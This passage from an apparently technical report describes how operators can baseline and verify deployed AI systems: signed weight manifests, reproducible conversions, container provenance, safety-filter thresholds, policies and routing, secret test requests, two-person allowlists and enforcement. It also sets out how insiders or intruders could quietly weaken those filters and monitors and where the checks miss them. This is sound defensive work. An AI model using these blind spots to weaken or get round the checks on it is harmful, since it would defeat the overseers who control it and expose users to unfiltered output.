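If the manifest lists a hash for each tensor instead of each file, the hashes still match when whole tensors are moved between files. The documentation of the OpenSSF software mentions tensors as a possible unit, but version 1.1.1 supports only files and parts of files. Gan and Ghodsi's system can record a hash for each layer of a model, which is useful when fine-tuning is supposed to change only some layers. If engineers meant to retrain only the last four layers and an earlier layer has changed too, someone needs to explain why. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights alone and store the changes in a small additional file, called an adapter. The original's hashes still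 match, but the operator also needs a baseline for the adapter and a signed record of which original it belongs to.

For quantised copies, the most convincing evidence is a conversion that someone else can repeat. The operator records the hash of the original, the exact version of the conversion software, its settings and any sample data it used. A second team runs the same conversion on a separate machine. If every bit of the two copies matches, an intruder who altered them would have had to tamper with both machines in the same way, or with the software they share. Tinfoil applies this idea to packaging. It starts from one exact version of a public model and arranges the files in a fixed way, so anyone can rebuild the package and compare root hashes.

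Some conversions can't be repeated exactly, because different chips and software versions can round numbers differently. Spoczynski and Melara note that randomness and hardware-specific optimisations also make machine-learning pipelines hard to reproduce, which is a particular problem for fine-tuning. When a conversion isn't repeatable, the operator has to give each copy its own baseline, and CoSAI calls for a new signature whenever someone retrains, fine-tunes or quantises a model. A separate baseline is weaker evidence than a repeated conversion, because if somebody tampers with a copy while making it, the new baseline will match the tampered weights.

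A signed statement of how each copy was made narrows this gap. CoSAI calls linking such statements together "signature chaining". The OpenSSF format does not yet handle long chains well. Each file can carry only one kind of statement, so a model that has been converted many times could end up with tens of signature files. Maruseac's group plans to combine these in version 2, including statements such as "model B is a quantised copy of model A". One proposal puts each statement on its own line, but Maruseac notes that somebody could then delete a line. *PAL\*M* (2026) proposes using secure hardware to attest to the conversion, so that a verifier does not have to trust whoever ran it.

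A model served at three levels of precision and in two file layouts needs six baselines, and each new release requires a new set. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that a typical production service may have to verify dozens of variants a day, using hours of processor time. Verifying two dozen copies the size of our example would take almost three hours.

Sometimes nobody recorded the conversion. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes software that estimates whether two models share an origin. It compares their structure first and, if that is inconclusive, looks for patterns in the weights that survive fine-tuning. This can expose a model whose publisher falsely claims to have trained it from scratch. It cannot replace a baseline, because patterns that survive fine-tuning would probably also survive a small malicious edit, and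 the software would then still identify the tampered copy as related to the original.

### What makes a baseline trustworthy

A baseline should start from a clean state, which in practice means hashing the weights as early as possible. CoSAI warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them, so its signature cannot reveal a change made earlier. An operator who signs both at the end of training and just before publication can compare the two manifests and investigate any difference.

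A baseline recorded at the end of training may be too late to catch earlier tampering. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who sabotaged the company's internal models. Maruseac describes cases in which interns altered a checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model) and training then resumed from it. A baseline of the finished model would have included the damage. Hashing each checkpoint when the training software saves it, and checking the hash before training resumes, would have revealed the change.

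Operators who download a model must make sure they start with the right one. Maruseac says that several accounts on Hugging Face offer Llama models, but only one belongs to Meta, which makes them. Others belong to security researchers who want to show that users can't rely on a familiar name. Operators should therefore decide in advance whose signature to accept.

The baseline also needs to be stored separately, for example on read-only media, as Kim and Spafford advised for Tripwire. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), joint guidance from government agencies, recommends archiving hashes and encrypted copies of every release in a tamper-proof location. It also recommends keeping the hashes and encryption keys in a secure vault or hardware security module, so that nobody can get the keys and the encrypted model from the same place. Operators can use the archived copies to restore a model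 if a hash check reveals a change.

A hardware security module is a device that signs data without releasing the secret key. The OpenSSF software has worked with such devices, including small USB ones, since version 1.1. These devices prevent an intruder from copying the key, but an intruder who controls a connected machine may still be able to request a signature.

Dhekne's software, *modelstamp*, can protect a manifest with a secret that the signer and the checker share, so anyone who can check a manifest can also forge one. That may be acceptable on a single machine, but with a thousand servers, an intruder needs to break into only one to get the secret. A digital signature avoids this because the servers hold only a public key, which can verify signatures but not make them. The operator still has to stop intruders from replacing that public key.

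Sigstore's preferred method avoids long-lived keys. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the signer proves their identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. A log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from then records the signing. This is meant to stop a rogue insider from quietly releasing a model in the company's name. The log cannot prevent the signing, though, and it exposes the insider only if someone at the company watches for unexpected signatures, which Sigstore instructs signers to do in its documentation.

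### What a match proves

A passing full check shows that the files on disk, when the program read them, matched byte for byte the files the expected signer approved. For practical purposes, this rules out accidental damage, a swapped model and any edit made after signing.

A valid signature does not show that a model is the current release. An old release still has a valid signature, so an intruder who restores old weights, with their weaknesses, can restore the matching manifest too. Dhekne tested this kind of replay and, as expected, Modelstamp accepted it. To detect it, the operator needs a separate, protected record of which release is current, and the check must also compare the manifest with that record.

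A match also does not show that the signed model was good to begin with, because a backdoor planted in training becomes part of the baseline. *BadEngram* and Dhekne both state this limit, which better hashing cannot remove. CoSAI addresses it by letting publishers attach further signed claims, for example that a model reached a certain score on a safety test. The signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has edited it since, but whether the claim is true depends on the test and on the honesty of the people who ran it.

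## How are serving code, settings and safety filters tracked?

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, share an underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners received it. If both products load identical weight files, a server that gave the public Mythos 5 by mistake would pass every check of its weights. The products differ in the software and settings around the model, so an operator has to track those too.

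### The computational graph

A model's computational graph lists the operations the model performs with its weights, such as additions and multiplications, and their order. Some common formats for deployed models, including ONNX, store this graph explicitly. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) showed that a change to the graph can alter a language model's behaviour without changing the learned weights, so a checksum of the weights still matches.

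Their main remedy is to hash or sign the full graph, so that any change to the operations or their order invalidates the signature. They also propose a public registry of graph hashes for trusted releases, and automatic comparisons at each deployment, after which a person reviews any differences.

A manifest with a hash for every file in the model's folder already covers the file that contains the computation graph, but a manifest with a hash for each tensor needs a separate entry for the graph. Optimisation software rewrites graphs for legitimate reasons, so the operator should hash the version that the server will run.

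### Pinning the code

Serving code includes the operator's own programs and many third-party packages. Operators often ship all of it as a container image, which *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026) describes as a packaged snapshot of a file system that other machines can run. Docker, a popular tool, builds these images from recipes called Dockerfiles.

Pinning software means identifying its exact contents instead of using a label. The label "python:3.11-slim" refers to whichever container image the publisher currently keeps under that name, so the contents can change even if the build file doesn't. An image's hash identifies only that image. Similarly, an instruction to install Flask, a tool for building web services, normally fetches the newest version, while "flask==3.0.0" always specifies the same one.

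A lock file extends this to every package, including those that other packages need, and usually records a hash for each. A version number is also just a label, but the hashes should make the installer reject a substituted package, such as the malicious dependency that got into PyTorch's nightly build.

The operator can add an image's hash to the manifest and configure servers to refuse any other image. This shows that a server started the approved image, but not that the image came from the source code that engineers reviewed. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, intruders compromised the build system, which turned source code into finished programs, so that it added malicious behaviour to each build. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software between source and user, lists this attack among its examples. A baseline taken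 from one of these builds would keep matching, as would the baseline of a poisoned model.

### Linking a program to its source

One way to detect a compromised build is to repeat it elsewhere and compare the results. A build is reproducible if an independent party with the same source code, instructions and build environment gets a bit-for-bit identical copy. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes this from a verifiable build, where an outsider who has only the published program can recover enough information to repeat the build. An operator checking its own code already has that information, so verifiability matters more to outside auditors and to operators checking downloaded packages.

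Few container images are reproducible. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, sampled 2,000 actively maintained projects on GitHub and tried to build an image from each one twice. The build worked for 1,123 of them, with these results:

| Outcome | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identical images without any adjustment | 30 | 2.7% |
| Identical after fixing the timestamps | 209 | 18.6% |
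| Still different | 884 | 78.7% |

Leftover logs, caches and differences in compiled programs were common causes of mismatches. Solarin ran both builds on the same platform, so a second team with different equipment would probably get even fewer matches. But most of these projects had no particular reason to aim for identical builds. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* cites high rates of reproducible builds for Debian and Nix, two large software collections whose maintainers build packages centrally. An operator that controls its own build system can likewise remove most of the causes, but *Kettle* (2026) warns that one non-reproducible component anywhere in the chain breaks the guarantee.

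A mismatch between two builds is also weak evidence of tampering. Solarin rebuilt the official image for the programming language Go from its published recipe, and two of its five layers differed in size, one by nine bytes and the other by two, because of timestamps and other metadata. A person can find the cause by opening the files, but has to do so for each mismatch.

The alternative is a signed record of who or what built a program, by what process and from which inputs. Security engineers call this provenance. At SLSA's lowest level the record only has to exist, and SLSA's *Build* calls it "trivial to bypass or forge". Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign the record, which protects against tampering after the build. Level 3 requires a hardened build service and protects against tampering during the build, as in the SolarWinds attack.

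A signed record helps only if someone checks it before deployment. SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* recommends confirming that the build service is trusted, the signature is valid, and the build used the expected parameters. A record with an unrecognised parameter should fail the check.

Parameters need tracking because the same source code, built with different parameters, can produce programs that behave differently. In 2025, for example, a compiler fault degraded some Claude models. Anthropic traced part of the problem to a default compiler setting that let some calculations run at 32-bit precision while others used 16 bits. Different parts of the system then gave different results for the most likely next word. Anthropic also runs Claude on three families of chips, each with its own optimisations, and an operator doing this needs a separate baseline for each family.

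A valid build record does not show that the source code is any good. A program's SLSA level doesn't apply to its dependencies, so a program with a Level 3 record can contain packages that have no record.

### Recording the software environment

The software that loads a model can change while the model file stays the same. Dhekne designed Modelstamp to detect this. When an engineer saves a model, Modelstamp writes a manifest containing the file's size and SHA-256 hash, the Python version, the platform, and the installed versions of up to nine machine-learning packages. Modelstamp then uses fixed rules to select the packages that matter to that model. For a model made with scikit-learn, a library for conventional machine learning, it selects scikit-learn and three packages that scikit-learn commonly relies on.

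Modelstamp checks the file's size and hash, then the software versions, before loading the model, because some model formats can run hidden code as they load. If the hash is wrong, Modelstamp doesn't load the model. A changed software version only produces a warning by default, because the new version may cause no problems, but the operator can configure Modelstamp to block the model instead.

Dhekne tested Modelstamp on 14 pairs of environments, saving a model in one and checking it in the other. Ten pairs differed in a relevant package, and Modelstamp named the right one each time. It correctly reported no relevant package changes in the other four, including one in which Dhekne changed six unrelated packages. When Dhekne made the same six changes and also updated scikit-learn from version 1.5.1 to 1.5.2, Modelstamp reported only scikit-learn. Dhekne built these cases to confirm that Modelstamp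 applies its rules correctly, so the 14 correct results don't measure its detection rate.

The median check took 0.032 seconds for a 10 MiB file, 0.326 seconds for 100 MiB and 3.334 seconds for 1 GiB. The timings include hashing but not version comparison, which should add very little time because it involves few packages.

Modelstamp would need more work before it could protect a large language model. It does not track PyTorch, ONNX or graphics drivers. It also reads each package's version number from the package's own description, so it would miss an edit that left the number unchanged. This makes it better at finding forgotten upgrades than tampering. Hashing the whole container image would reveal an edited package. Graphics drivers are usually installed on the host machine, not in the image, so the operator has to record them separately.

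### The parts of a safety filter

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists six controls on its deployment page, all of which protect model weights. None covers safety filters or their settings. Yet a filter has several parts, often in different places, and changing any of them can weaken it.

| Part | A change that would weaken the filter | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | A new version misses an entire topic | Hash of every file |
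| Written policy | Someone adds an exception | Hash and a saved copy |
| Threshold | The score needed for a block rises | The value in force on each server |
| Word list | A term disappears | Hash and a saved copy |
| Routing rules | Flagged requests go to the wrong model | All the rules, with each destination |
| System prompt | A safety instruction disappears | Hash of the fully assembled text |
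| Feature switches | The filter is off for one group of users | The state of each switch for each group |

Classifier weights are the easiest part of a safety filter to track, because the methods for a large model's weights work equally well on a small one. But in some filters the weights contain only part of the rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes two inputs, a written policy and the content to judge against it. Developers can change what the filter blocks by editing the policy, without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides ready-made policies of this kind for protecting teenagers. If someone replaced such a policy with one that allowed everything, the hashes of the filter's weights would still match the baseline.

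OpenAI uses a similar tool, Safety Reasoner, in its own products. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner then reviews it. The baseline has to include both stages, since Safety Reasoner cannot block content that never reaches it.

Routing rules determine what happens after a classifier flags a request. Flagged requests to Fable 5 go to a less capable model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026 and, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Claude Opus 5 by August. If someone changed the destination to a model without safeguards, users would get answers to their flagged requests. A count of flagged requests would not reveal the change, because the classifier would flag just as many as before.

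A system prompt may contain text that can change between conversations, such as the date or the user's name. When this text changes, so does the hash of the finished prompt. The operator can replace this text with fixed values before hashing, or hash the permanent text separately.

Feature switches turn functions on or off without a new release, often for only some users, so a system can have several approved states at once. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic says that while investigating complaints about its coding tool in 2026, it had trouble reproducing one bug, partly because its staff were in an internal experiment that excluded the public. A check that runs only under a staff account can likewise miss a filter that is off for everyone else.

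### A threshold that moves while every file matches

Suppose an operator has 400 servers, each with a settings file that gives the safety filter's blocking threshold as 0.5. Each server also checks a central settings service for newer values once a minute, so staff can adjust the filter without a restart.

Suppose somebody raises the safety classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 in the settings service. Within a minute, all 400 servers allow answers with danger scores between 0.5 and 0.95. The nightly check of file hashes still passes because the weights, the container image, the classifier and the settings file on each server, which still contains 0.5, have not changed.

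To find the change, the operator needs to hash the settings actually in force:

1. Each server lists the values its filter is using at that moment, after combining the file with anything the settings service has sent.
2. It writes the list in a fixed order and format, because the same values in a different order would give a different hash.
3. It computes the hash and sends it, along with the list, to a checking program on a separate machine.
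4. The checking program compares the hash with the approved one.

With invented hashes, the results look like this:

| | Settings file | Settings in force |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.5, hash 8c1e… | 0.5, hash 27fa… |
| After the change | 0.5, hash 8c1e… | 0.95, hash b093… |

The new hash in the last column triggers an alert, and the list shows which value changed. The list should leave out anything that normally differs between servers, such as the machine's name or the time, or every server would have its own hash. The operator should omit only a few values, because the check cannot detect changes to them.

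Checking only the central service would miss any server that had failed to receive an update or that somebody had altered directly, though it would be less work. If 398 servers report the approved hash and two do not, the operator knows which two to inspect.

Hourly checks also miss changes that are made and reversed between them, such as a threshold raised for ten minutes. The operator can detect such changes by logging the current settings hash with every request. The log can also cover settings sent with a request rather than stored on the server. One of Anthropic's faults in 2026 involved such a setting. From 26 March, its coding tool was supposed to tell the service to discard old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the tool repeat the instruction on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful. The change had passed several human and automated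 code reviews, and Anthropic did not fix the bug until 10 April.

However, each server reports on itself, so an intruder who can replace the reporting program can send the approved hash whatever the threshold is. Checking the hash of the container image makes this harder. Another safeguard is to test the filter from the outside, as a user would encounter it.

### Test requests with known outcomes

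An operator can regularly send the live system a set of test requests and confirm that it blocks the ones it should. The set should also include harmless requests, which the system should answer, since a filter that blocks everything is faulty too. The test requests should take the same route as users' requests, or they will test a different system from the one users reach.

The choice of requests matters a great deal. In this invented set, the numbers are the classifier's danger scores:

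| Test request | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly dangerous | 0.99 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Dangerous but indirect | 0.70 | Blocked | Allowed |
| Just over the line | 0.55 | Blocked | Allowed |
| Harmless | 0.10 | Allowed | Allowed |

If the operator had chosen only plainly dangerous requests, the tests would have kept passing after the threshold moved to 0.95. The requests that score 0.70 and 0.55 reveal the change. Even this set would miss a move from 0.5 to 0.54, but a hash of the settings would catch it.

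Filters also make mistakes when nobody has touched them. Anthropic's classifier for cybersecurity requests blocks one reported method of bypassing its safeguards in over 99% of cases. Suppose an operator tests a filter with 100 requests, and it has an independent 99% chance of blocking each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%, so an alarm at the first failure would go off in most tests. If the operator waits for five failures, false alarms fall to about one test in 300, and the alarm will still go off if someone turns the filter off completely.

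Requiring several failures before raising an alarm makes it harder to find a change that affects only a few servers. If a disabled filter affected 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing error did at first, a set of 100 requests would have a 55% chance of encountering it at least once, and one failure would not trigger an alarm. Hashing the live settings on every server would find the disabled filter in a single pass.

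Test requests also can't reveal a change that affects only a topic, language or group of users they don't cover. Somebody who knows the requests could make the filter treat them correctly and everything else differently. An operator should therefore keep the requests secret, replace some of them often and send them from ordinary-looking accounts.

Tests like these can detect a problem within minutes. The internet company Cloudflare (2025) runs a classifier that scores web traffic for signs of bots, and on 18 November 2025 a faulty data file for it caused a major outage. Errors reached customers at 11:28, and an automated test detected the problem at 11:31. Staff at first suspected an attack and did not stop distributing the faulty file until 14:24. The test did not identify the cause of the problem, whereas a comparison with a baseline can identify which part changed.

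The faulty file caused visible errors on Cloudflare's newer software. The older software produced no errors but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots would have blocked many real visitors. Sending a test request with a known score would have detected this failure, while counting errors alone would not.

### Why filters are harder to baseline than weights

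Filters change much more often than the model they protect. Soon after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make one of the model's safeguards visible to users, and that false positives might rise as it refined its classifiers. It announced a new cybersecurity classifier on 30 June and a new biology classifier on 7 August, and neither announcement mentions a change to Fable 5's weights. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. That makes four announced safeguard changes in twelve weeks.

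Other parts change at very different rates:

- Anthropic has updated the published prompts for its Claude apps slightly more than once a month.
- Its account of the 2025 faults includes three changes to serving code and settings within five days that August.
- OpenAI's staff can change a written policy on the live system in less time than it would take to retrain a classifier.
- Cloudflare generated a new data file for its bot classifier every five minutes, or 288 times a day.

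Operators do not publish how often they adjust thresholds, word lists and feature switches. These probably change more often than classifier weights, since editing them takes seconds and requires no training.

Legitimate changes can also look like sabotage. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, planning to narrow the filter later. For the August update, staff rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted internal and external experts, prepared new training data and retrained the classifier. They then verified that it still generally triggered on harmful content and on research that could be used for good or harm. In the company's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. An operator who saw that drop without knowing about the update would have good reason to suspect someone had disabled the filter. OpenAI also often starts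 with strict policies and adjusts them after launch, so a filter that becomes more permissive is not suspicious in itself.

Some updates are also urgent. On 12 June, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 over a report that researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic then trained the June classifier, which it announced 18 days after the restriction. An operator needs to be able to approve and record a new baseline that quickly, or staff will be tempted to skip the step.

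A model may also have more than one correct filter. For example, Anthropic has a programme that gives life-science professionals access to several Claude models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. Applying those safeguards to anyone else would be a serious fault. The baseline therefore has to specify which filter each group of users should get, and the check has to confirm that they get it.

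Nobody can approve each new hash by hand for files that change every few minutes. An operator might instead take a baseline of the program that generates the files, but this would not have prevented Cloudflare's outage. Staff had changed the permissions on a database, which caused the unchanged query that produced the file to return duplicate rows.

A limit on the file's contents would have worked better. The classifier normally used about 60 features (the traits it considers in each request), but the faulty file listed more than 200. A program that counted the features before distributing the file could have rejected it. Cloudflare has since said it will check the files it generates as strictly as files from users. A file with the usual number of features but the wrong contents would still pass, so the operator also needs to run test requests through the classifier after each update.

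## How is the allowlist built, and who may add to it?

Every legitimate update, from a new classifier to a one-word edit of a system prompt, will raise an alarm unless it matches an entry on the allowlist. Anyone who can add entries can therefore make any change look legitimate. An operator must decide how precisely each entry describes a change and how many people are needed to add one.

### What an entry can match

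Security engineers faced the question of precision long before chatbots, when they drew up lists of the programs that a computer may run. Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015), in *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, compare five properties of a file that an entry can match. (Their guide is Special Publication 800-167 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, and "whitelist" is an older word for allowlist.)

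| The entry matches | What it allows | Work to maintain | What happens at an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path (the file's folder) | Anything that anyone puts in the folder | Very little | The new file passes |
| File name | Any file with that name | Very little | The new file passes if it keeps the name |
| Size | Any file of that length | An edit whenever the length changes | New code usually fails, new weights often pass |
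| Publisher's signature | Everything the publisher has signed, including old versions | An edit for each new publisher or key | The new file passes |
| Exact hash | One file, whatever its name or folder | An entry for every version, and removal of old ones | The new file fails until someone adds its hash |

Sedgewick and colleagues call a file path on its own "very weak" as an allowlist check, though it becomes stronger if only a few administrators can write to the folder. They also warn that an attacker can defeat a file size check by crafting a malicious program of the same length as the original. With model weights, matching the size takes no extra effort, because fine-tuning a 140 GB model to misbehave doesn't change its size.

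They favour combining signatures with hashes. When an update arrives, the operator checks the publisher's signature to confirm that the update is genuine, then adds its hash to the list. An operator that downloads a model can also keep the publisher's signature, which shows where the model came from, and add its own to show that someone in the organisation approved it.

An allowlist of hashes has to be kept up to date. Legitimate software may stop working if its new hashes aren't added, and versions with known weaknesses can still run until their old hashes are removed. Many products therefore let an administrator name a program as a "trusted updater", and automatically add every file it creates or modifies to the list. This saves a lot of work, but it can make the list too broad, and an intruder who takes over the updater can approve any file.

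### Permitted states and permitted changes

The NIST guide describes lists of permitted states, in which each entry allows a file with a particular hash to run. An operator can also list permitted changes. Each entry then allows a particular part to go from version A to version B, between set times and under a specific approval.

Suppose version A of a safety filter misses a whole topic and version B fixes the problem. An intruder can restore the gap by reinstalling A. If A's hash is still on a list of permitted states, the check passes. A list of permitted changes includes A to B but not B to A, so reinstalling A raises an alarm. Engineers sometimes have good reasons to undo an update, so they can approve the rollback along with the update and let that approval expire after a few days.

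A list of permitted changes is also awkward for a new server, which has no earlier version to change from. A server that was offline while the others moved to B may go straight from A to C, which raises a false alarm. Most operators would probably want both a list of permitted states, for what a server may load when it starts, and a list of permitted changes, for what the monitor accepts afterwards. The two lists have to agree, so A and B are both permitted states while an update from A to B is spreading, and A should come off the list of states when the time allowed for the update ends.

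### An entry for a filter update

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that an operator's logs show who approved a deployment, what testing took place and how the model is supposed to behave. An allowlist entry can hold all of this. Here is an invented one for an update to a classifier that blocks dangerous cybersecurity requests:

| Field | Content | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1187 | Links the entry to logs and alarms |
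| Part | Cybersecurity classifier: weights, written policy, threshold | Nothing else may change under this entry |
| Place | All public servers, but not those for trusted partners | The same change elsewhere raises an alarm |
| Old version | Manifest hash 51c3… | The update may replace only a known state |
| New version | Manifest hash 6d40… | Only this exact version passes |
| Readable difference | New weights; two policy sentences reworded; threshold from 0.50 to 0.55 | Reviewers can't read a hash |
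| Expected effect | 10–20% fewer blocks; at least 96 of 100 dangerous test requests still blocked | Staff can compare it with what happens |
| Evidence | Hash of the test report | Nobody can swap the report later |
| Window | Tuesday 09:00 to Thursday 09:00 | Limits how long the permission lasts |
| Return | New version to old, until the following Tuesday | Staff can undo the update quickly |
| Author | Engineer A | May not approve this entry |
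| Approvers | B (filter team), C (security team) | Two people besides the author |
| Signatures | B's and C's, over every field above | Any later edit makes them invalid |

Reviewers read a description of how the new version differs from the old one, but the monitor matches the new version's hash. If whoever makes the change also writes the description, it could mention a small rise in the threshold while the hash belongs to a version with a much larger rise. A program should therefore produce the description by comparing saved copies of the two versions. This works for the policy and the threshold. For the weights, the program can report only that they have changed, so reviewers have to rely on the training record and the test results.

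### From request to retirement

Most of this life cycle already exists for ordinary software. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the company's rules, as of May 2024, for software on Borg, the system that runs its programs on clusters of servers. An update to the invented classifier could go through the following steps:

1. **Proposal.** On Monday, engineer A submits the new classifier. The build system produces the manifest and fills in the hashes, so that A never types them.
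2. **Review.** B, whose team owns the filter, reads the difference and the test report. Google likewise requires a system's owners to approve changes to it, and its default policy puts settings through the same review as code.
3. **Second approval.** C has not worked on the classifier and considers whether the filter should become more permissive at all, and whether the place and window are as narrow as they could be.
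4. **Signing.** B and C each sign the complete entry with their own key. If A then corrects so much as a comma in the policy, the hash changes and both have to look again.
5. **Match.** On Tuesday the servers begin to update. The monitor finds a new hash on each and looks for an entry with the right part, place, old version, new version and time. It verifies both signatures, accepts the change and replaces that server's baseline.
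6. **Expiry.** On Thursday at 09:00 the window closes. A server that switches to the new version on Friday raises an alarm, and so does one that never left the old version. The following Tuesday, the permission to go back lapses too.

The operator keeps the expired entry and the files it refers to as a record. Google keeps the human-readable source of its deployed code for at least 18 months.

A two-day window will trigger some alarms for updates that are just late. A window of several months would avoid these alarms, but an old entry could then let through a change long after everyone had forgotten the reasons for it.

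### Author, approver and keeper

The author, the approver and the keeper should be different people. The author writes the change, the approver decides whether to accept it, and the keeper runs the software that stores the allowlist and determines whose signatures count.

If authors can approve their own changes, one dishonest engineer, or anyone with one stolen password, can tamper with the system. An author who also keeps the allowlist can get a harmless version approved and then add the hash of a different one. An approver who also keeps the allowlist can add entries for changes nobody else has seen.

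Signatures reduce how much the operator has to trust the keeper. A keeper without the approvers' keys cannot forge an entry and can only delete or withhold one, which causes false alarms that somebody will notice. But a keeper who can add approvers can add an accomplice or a fictitious person, so the register of approvers needs the same protection as the list. At Google, a change to the policy on what code may run is a code change that needs review. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) recommends that customers of Google's cloud service put the policy, the register of approvers and the approvals in three separate projects, each with its own access rights.

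A rough calculation shows how much a second person adds. Suppose 20 engineers can approve changes, and an intruder has a 1% chance each year of taking over any one of their accounts. If one account is enough, the chance that the intruder gets one is

1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup> = 18%

If the intruder needs two accounts, the probability falls to 1.7%. With five approvers instead of 20, it is about 0.1%. The real benefit is smaller because the calculation assumes that takeovers are independent, and a phishing campaign that fools one engineer may well fool another. The calculation also leaves out the risk that an executive orders two subordinates to sign, so at least one approver should report to someone else.

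Servers have to enforce these rules, since whoever edited Grok's prompt in May 2025 bypassed an existing review process. Google's check runs even when the person requesting a deployment is authorised to make one. However, Google makes an exception for the iterative development of machine-learning code, which it says is not suited to human review before deployment. It uses other controls there but does not describe them. Experiments need this exception, but an AI company shouldn't extend it to the models and filters that the public uses.

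### Emergency changes

When a service is failing at night, two approvers may be hard to find. If the operator has no emergency procedure, staff will create an unofficial one, such as sharing an administrator password.

Google lets a developer override the check with an emergency flag, but the developer must give a reason. The system logs the reason with a snapshot of the code, and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service. At least once a day, a separate process also looks for programs deployed this way. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* describes a similar option for cloud customers, called "breakglass", which lets an unapproved image run and marks it in the audit log for later review.

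An intruder may also try to use the emergency procedure, so the notification should go to people whom the person making the change cannot silence, and the permission should last for hours rather than weeks. Someone who took no part in the emergency then reviews the change and writes a normal entry for it or has it undone. If staff use the emergency procedure every week, the normal one is probably too slow.

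Operators can handle many emergencies routinely by approving the likely responses in advance. A standing entry could let the engineer on duty restore the last approved version or switch the service off, as xAI did with Grok's replies in July 2025. It would also be reasonable to let one person tighten a filter in an emergency but require two to loosen it, because a filter that blocks too much annoys users, while one that blocks too little may contribute to serious harm.

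### Raising an alarm or refusing to load

Sedgewick and colleagues distinguish two modes of allowlisting. In audit mode, the system logs software that is not on the list but lets it run. In enforcement mode, the system blocks that software. A monitor that only raises alarms works like audit mode, since it cannot prevent a change from taking effect.

The Sigstore project's add-on for Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software on clusters of servers, is an example of enforcement for AI models. Kubernetes starts programs in small groups called pods. As Sigstore describes it, the add-on works as follows:

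1. An engineer puts a label on each pod that loads a model.
2. When somebody asks Kubernetes to create a pod with that label, the add-on inserts a small checking program that has to finish before the main program can start.
3. The checking program looks up a rule that gives the location of the model and its signature, and the identity of the expected signer.
4. It verifies the signature and compares the model's files with the signed hashes.
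5. If everything matches, the main program starts. Otherwise the pod does not start, and no user gets an answer from that model.

The rule names a signer instead of a hash, so it has the usual weakness of publisher-based entries. If it gives only an engineer's email address, any model the engineer has ever signed will pass, including old ones. Another of Sigstore's examples is narrower because it ties the signature to an automated release process at a particular version.

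The label is a bigger weakness. The add-on ignores pods without one, and adding one to an existing pod has no effect until Kubernetes recreates the pod. An operator therefore needs a separate rule forbidding unlabelled pods from serving models. The add-on is also new, and Sigstore introduced it as alpha software. Red Hat classes its own version as a technology preview, which it does not recommend for production (*Chapter 2. Technology previews*).

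Refusing unapproved changes prevents the damage from starting. Even with hourly checks, Grok could have posted strange replies for up to an hour after the May 2025 edit to its prompt. If the software that distributes prompts had refused any prompt without two signatures, Grok would have posted none of them. Refusal also works when nobody is awake to read an alarm.

The argument for raising an alarm rather than refusing to start is that allowlists contain mistakes. If someone forgets to add a hash, an alarm takes up a few minutes of an engineer's time, while refusal may stop every new server from starting during a surge in demand. Sedgewick and colleagues urge particular care with industrial control systems, which have to keep running. Refusal also delays each start until the check finishes. In a single trial described in Sigstore's *Model Signing*, verifying a 14 GB model took under two seconds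 on a machine with 48 virtual processors, but about two minutes on one with two.

Google has moved from monitoring towards refusal. Lees and Chuvakin write that when the company only monitored, its operations team spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. New projects now typically enforce the rules almost from the start, after a brief period of monitoring to check that the rules are correct. Google launches more than four billion containers a week, so enforcement is evidently possible at that scale. Lees and Chuvakin still advise newcomers to begin with monitoring, as the NIST guide does, because existing systems always contain something that nobody listed.

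An operator can choose a different mode for each part. Weights and container images rarely change and load at a definite moment, so refusing to load unlisted versions works well for them. Thresholds and word lists can change while a server is running, after any startup check, so the operator also has to monitor them. If a server rejects an unlisted safety filter, it should fall back on the last approved filter or accept no requests until it has one. Otherwise, an intruder could turn off filtering by tampering with the filter.

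Servers that block unlisted software still need alarms, because someone may alter a program after it has started or find a way to bypass the block. Google checks programs when they start and daily while they run.

### Public logs of signatures

Suppose an intruder steals a release engineer's login and uses it to sign a doctored filter. The signature is valid, so the servers will accept the filter. The operator needs a way to learn that the signature exists.

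Sigstore keeps a public log of signatures, and a verifier can require proof that a signature is in it. The log is a Merkle tree of signing events, so the proof is a short list of sibling hashes. If somebody deleted or altered an old event, anyone who had saved an earlier root hash could show that the new log does not extend the old one.

To use the log, the operator runs a program that:

1. collects every new event under any of the operator's signing identities;
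2. looks for an allowlist entry with the same hash;
3. raises an alarm if there isn't one.

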